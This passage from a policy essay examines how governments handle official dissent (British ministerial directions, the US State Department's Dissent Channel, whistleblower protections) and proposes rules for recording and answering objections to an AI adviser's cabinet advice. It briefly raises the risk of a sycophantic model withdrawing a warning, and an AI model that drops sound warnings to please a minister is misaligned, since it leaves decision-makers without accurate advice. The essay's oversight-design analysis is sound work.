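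The direction did not stop the scheme. Britain's Supreme Court ruled it unlawful in November 2023, and a new government cancelled it in July 2024, after only four people, all volunteers, had gone to Rwanda. The new Home Secretary put the cost at £700 million. Rycroft (2024) explained in *Sir Matthew Rycroft to Nick Timothy MP 16 August 2024* that this figure also covers preparing for flights and implementing a related migration law. The cost does not prove that his doubts about deterrence were right, since the scheme never operated at any scale. But anyone could learn from two short letters who had been warned, about what, and why the minister went ahead, while the Australian commissions needed years to answer the same questions about Robodebt.

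The case also shows that a direction records only the problems that the official has recognised. Rycroft objected to the scheme's value for money, while the court objected to the risk that Rwanda would send refugees back to danger. A direction can also go out of date. In December 2023 Rycroft (2023) told MPs that the 2022 direction covered all the payments to Rwanda, including one of £50 million expected in the following financial year. The Treasury advises accounting officers to consider whether they need a new direction when circumstances change.

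Parliament can question the official about the objection, as the Public Accounts Committee did that same month (*Oral evidence*, 2023). The government has presumed since 2011 that it will publish directions, according to its list, *Ministerial Directions*, but the public does not see every one. When asked whether ministers had issued any confidential directions since July 2024, Murray replied for the Treasury that it does not publish such information (*Ministerial Powers*, 2026).

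The biggest weakness is that only the accounting officer can ask for a direction. A similar rule in Australia would have helped in 2015 only if the legal objection had reached Finn Pratt, the secretary of Social Services, and he had accepted it. If an AI system advises cabinet, more junior officials also need a way to demand an answer.

### The Dissent Channel in Washington

The US State Department has had a formal way for staff to dissent for more than fifty years. In February 1971, during the Vietnam War, it gave officers the right to submit a dissenting statement. The first instructions for using that right, issued that November, did not require the department to act on a dissent. The head of the Open Forum, an association of younger officers, objected and asked for an office to distribute and respond to dissents. The department created the Dissent Channel in April 1972 and put its Policy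 Planning Staff in charge (Berndt and Holzer, *The State Department Dissent Channel*).

The Congressional Research Service (2017) gave the deadlines as two working days to acknowledge a message and 30 to 60 for a substantive reply. Staff sent an average of almost nine messages a year between 1972 and 2017, with a record 33 in 1977.

The channel's effect is hard to judge because the department keeps the messages confidential. Berndt and Holzer think it influences policy, but Berndt is a State Department historian and Holzer used to oversee the channel. Their best-known example is a telegram from April 1971, before the channel formally existed, in which staff at the consulate in Dhaka urged Washington to intervene against mass killings by the Pakistani army. The telegram won support inside the department but did not change American policy.

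The deadlines can also be too long. On 13 July 2021, according to The Wall Street Journal, 23 staff at the American embassy in Kabul warned through the channel that the Afghan government could soon collapse. The Taliban took the city on 15 August. The secretary of state, Antony Blinken, said he had read the message and responded to it, but the rules would have given him until 24 August, thirty working days after the warning.

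The channel still formally exists. A section of the State Department's staff manual dated January 2026 exempts messages sent through it from the usual review of employees' statements (State Department, 2026), but this does not establish that anyone still replies on time.

A British minister who does not reply to an objection holds up the policy. Far more people can object through the Dissent Channel, which American diplomats use, but the policy continues in the meantime, so officials have less reason to answer an awkward message quickly.

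### Three disagreements about an AI adviser's work

A cabinet could combine the wide access of the Dissent Channel with the pressure of a ministerial direction. The deadlines below are based on the Australian timetable, which allows two business days between the near-final paper and the final one.

| Disagreement | Who records it | Who must answer, and by when | If nobody does |
|---|---|---|---|
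| An official thinks the AI's advice is wrong | The official, in the record of that advice | The person who signed for the advice, within two business days | A disputed reassurance comes out of the paper; a disputed warning stays in |
| The AI warns against something a minister wants | The software, before the minister's staff see the output | An official checks the warning within one business day; if it is sound, the minister replies before the final paper goes out | An unchecked warning goes to every minister; an unanswered one delays the proposal |
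| A second adviser disagrees with the first | The cabinet secretariat | A lawyer on the law or a finance official on the costing, before the final paper goes out | Ministers get both answers, marked as unresolved |

When an official objects to a passage in the AI's advice and nobody responds by the deadline, whether the passage is removed has to depend on its content. A warning should stay, because otherwise an official could bury it by objecting and waiting for the deadline to pass. Removing an unproven reassurance is much safer. For example, if an AI adviser had written that Robodebt would not change how officials assessed income, an objection from Social Services would have removed that sentence under this rule unless somebody defended it.

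The person who objected should also decide whether the reply settles the matter. In March 2015 Scott Britton acknowledged Social Services' warning about legislation, but nobody changed the cabinet paper. If the objector is not satisfied, ministers should receive the objection in the objector's own words, within the half page that departments already get for comments. Otherwise colleagues may soften it, as Palmen's did with a sentence of her memo before it reached the director.

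When the AI warns against a minister's preference, an official should check the warning before the minister has to respond, because answering every warning directly would waste a lot of ministers' time on false alarms. If the official agrees with the warning, the minister responds to the official, who can explain the problem and answer follow-up questions. If the official rejects it, the official's name and reason go on the record. The software has to save the warning before the official checks it, in case a sycophantic model withdraws it.

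The minister should be free to overrule advice about priorities with a sentence such as "I think the hardship is justified by the savings." But a lawyer needs to answer a warning that the scheme is unlawful, because the minister's preferences don't affect whether the scheme is lawful.

**When a second adviser disagrees with the first**, most of the disagreements will probably be false alarms. Take the earlier example of 51 proposals, 2 of which have a real legal obstacle. Suppose two AI advisers each catch 90 per cent of real obstacles and wrongly flag 10 per cent of sound proposals, and that their mistakes are independent:

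Sound proposals they disagree about: 49 × 2 × 0.10 × 0.90 ≈ 8.8

Real obstacles they disagree about: 2 × 2 × 0.10 × 0.90 ≈ 0.4

Real obstacles both miss: 2 × 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.02

Lawyers would have to settle about nine disagreements in each budget, and in most budgets all of them would concern sound proposals, so the lawyers might soon stop taking disagreements seriously. But one adviser alone would miss one obstacle every five budgets, while the pair would miss one every fifty. The real improvement would probably be smaller because two models may share mistakes, so it makes sense to use a human as the second adviser for the proposals that could do the most harm.

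### Does it matter whether the objector means it?

A government could also tell an AI system to argue against every proposal. Research on people gives some reason to doubt that assigned objections are as good as real ones.

In *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (2001), the psychologist Charlan Nemeth, with Brown and Rogers, found that a sincere dissenter in a group stimulated more and better thinking about a problem than someone appointed to play devil's advocate. This was true even when the devil's advocate held the view they were arguing for. In *Improving Decision Making by Means of Dissent* (2001), Nemeth and colleagues found that a devil's advocate could lead people to think of more arguments for the position they already held.

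These experiments measured the thoughts and solutions people produced, so they don't show that real decisions turn out better. In a 1986 experiment by Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan, groups that used a devil's advocate made better recommendations than groups that simply sought consensus. An appointed critic is probably better than none, but worse than a colleague who really thinks the plan is a mistake.

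In *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) gave groups a recommendation from an AI system and had a language model argue against either that recommendation or the group's majority view. They found evidence that arguing against the recommendation could help groups judge when to rely on it. The added argument usually did not make the task feel much more burdensome.

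*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) tested a situation closer to a minister's. Two language models argued for different answers to a question about a text that the human judge could not read. Judges chose the right answer 88 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent without the models' help. This suggests that people can learn something from a dispute between advisers who know more than they do. But each question had one correct answer, and the judges could see which quotations from the text were genuine, neither of which is true of a debate about whether savings justify hardship.

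Both experiments used models that are now old, and neither involved ministers. They support using AI to find objections more than they support relying on it as the only objector. A model could list the best arguments against a proposal, and an official who knows the subject could then be asked whether any of them is convincing. An official who says yes is a sincere dissenter and can sign the objection. The official needs to be free to say no, because otherwise the signature would not show sincere disagreement.

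### Protection for people who object

Officials also need to know that an objection won't end their careers. Australia's Public Interest Disclosure Act 2013 protects federal public servants who report wrongdoing, such as unlawful conduct or maladministration, but not those who only disagree with a government policy. In the United States, the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, warned that whistleblower protections do not always cover dissent about policy. POGO (2020) quotes the federal office that handles whistleblower cases as calling it "untested" whether these protections cover use of a dissent channel.

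Whistleblower laws might protect an official who reports that an AI adviser has hidden a legal problem, but they might not protect one who says its savings forecast is much too optimistic, although the forecast could do as much damage. The rules for the adviser should therefore protect any honest objection to its work, whether or not it alleges wrongdoing.

Whistleblower law is also slow. An Australian agency normally has 90 days to investigate a disclosure, but the cabinet committee approved Robodebt 64 days after Social Services objected in writing.

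After the 2026 corruption findings, the Australia Institute, a think tank, renewed its call for a Whistleblower Protection Authority. It also wanted an early independent review of the National Anti-Corruption Commission and more freedom for the commission to hold public hearings, according to the news site The Point. The Point also reported that public servants had admitted witnessing at least 554 instances of corruption, including fraud and cronyism, without reporting them. People who don't report fraud are also unlikely to point out, unasked, that a proposal the minister favours rests on a bad forecast.

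A new authority could help people who suffer for speaking up, but its help would usually come after the decision. Taylor's difficulty was more basic. She raised the problem with the head of her department, but the scheme continued.

### Will objections become a ritual, or slow things down?

Governments can make dissent ineffective by welcoming it. George Ball, a senior State Department official, argued against escalating the Vietnam War in the 1960s. James Thomson, who worked in the White House at the time, wrote in 1968 that once Ball began to express doubts, his colleagues "warmly institutionalized" him as their devil's advocate. Ball could make his case and his colleagues could feel that they had heard the other side, but the war continued.

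An AI system that objects to everything would probably be ignored within weeks. Human objections could be ignored too, if officials began to file one with every paper to protect themselves. British ministerial directions have mostly avoided this because officials rarely ask for them. Durrant, of the Institute for Government, a think tank, reports in *The increase in ministerial directions should not become a habit* that there were 19 in 2020, during the pandemic, compared with an average of fewer than three a year before. Durrant thought the increase was understandable in a crisis but worried that ministers would get used to it.

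A cabinet secretariat can keep objections rare by requiring each one to identify a specific claim and what would settle it. "The law requires fortnightly income and this method uses an annual average" would qualify, but "this scheme is risky" would not. The independent auditor could read a sample of the replies to check whether they addressed the objection. The success rate of objections would be a poor test, because a department could raise it by discouraging hopeless objections or conceding trivial ones.

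The complaint about delay is weaker, because Patel answered Rycroft on the day he wrote, and a minister may give a direction orally if they promptly confirm it in writing. HM Treasury's *Spending in a Crisis* (2026) treats directions as a way for urgent spending to go ahead when it fails the usual standards. The official's judgement stays on the record, and the official must still bring the spending into line with the standards as soon as possible.

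An AI adviser could work under a similar emergency rule. If ministers had to decide that night, they could go ahead after seeing a one-line note of the objection. The person responsible would then have ten business days to answer it, and if they didn't, the decision would return to the cabinet. For decisions that can't be reversed after ten days, such as a military strike, the note may be the only protection. Few welfare policies are irreversible in that way. Human Services could have spent an extra fortnight in 2015 finding out whether averaging was lawful, because the backlog of mismatched records would still have been there.
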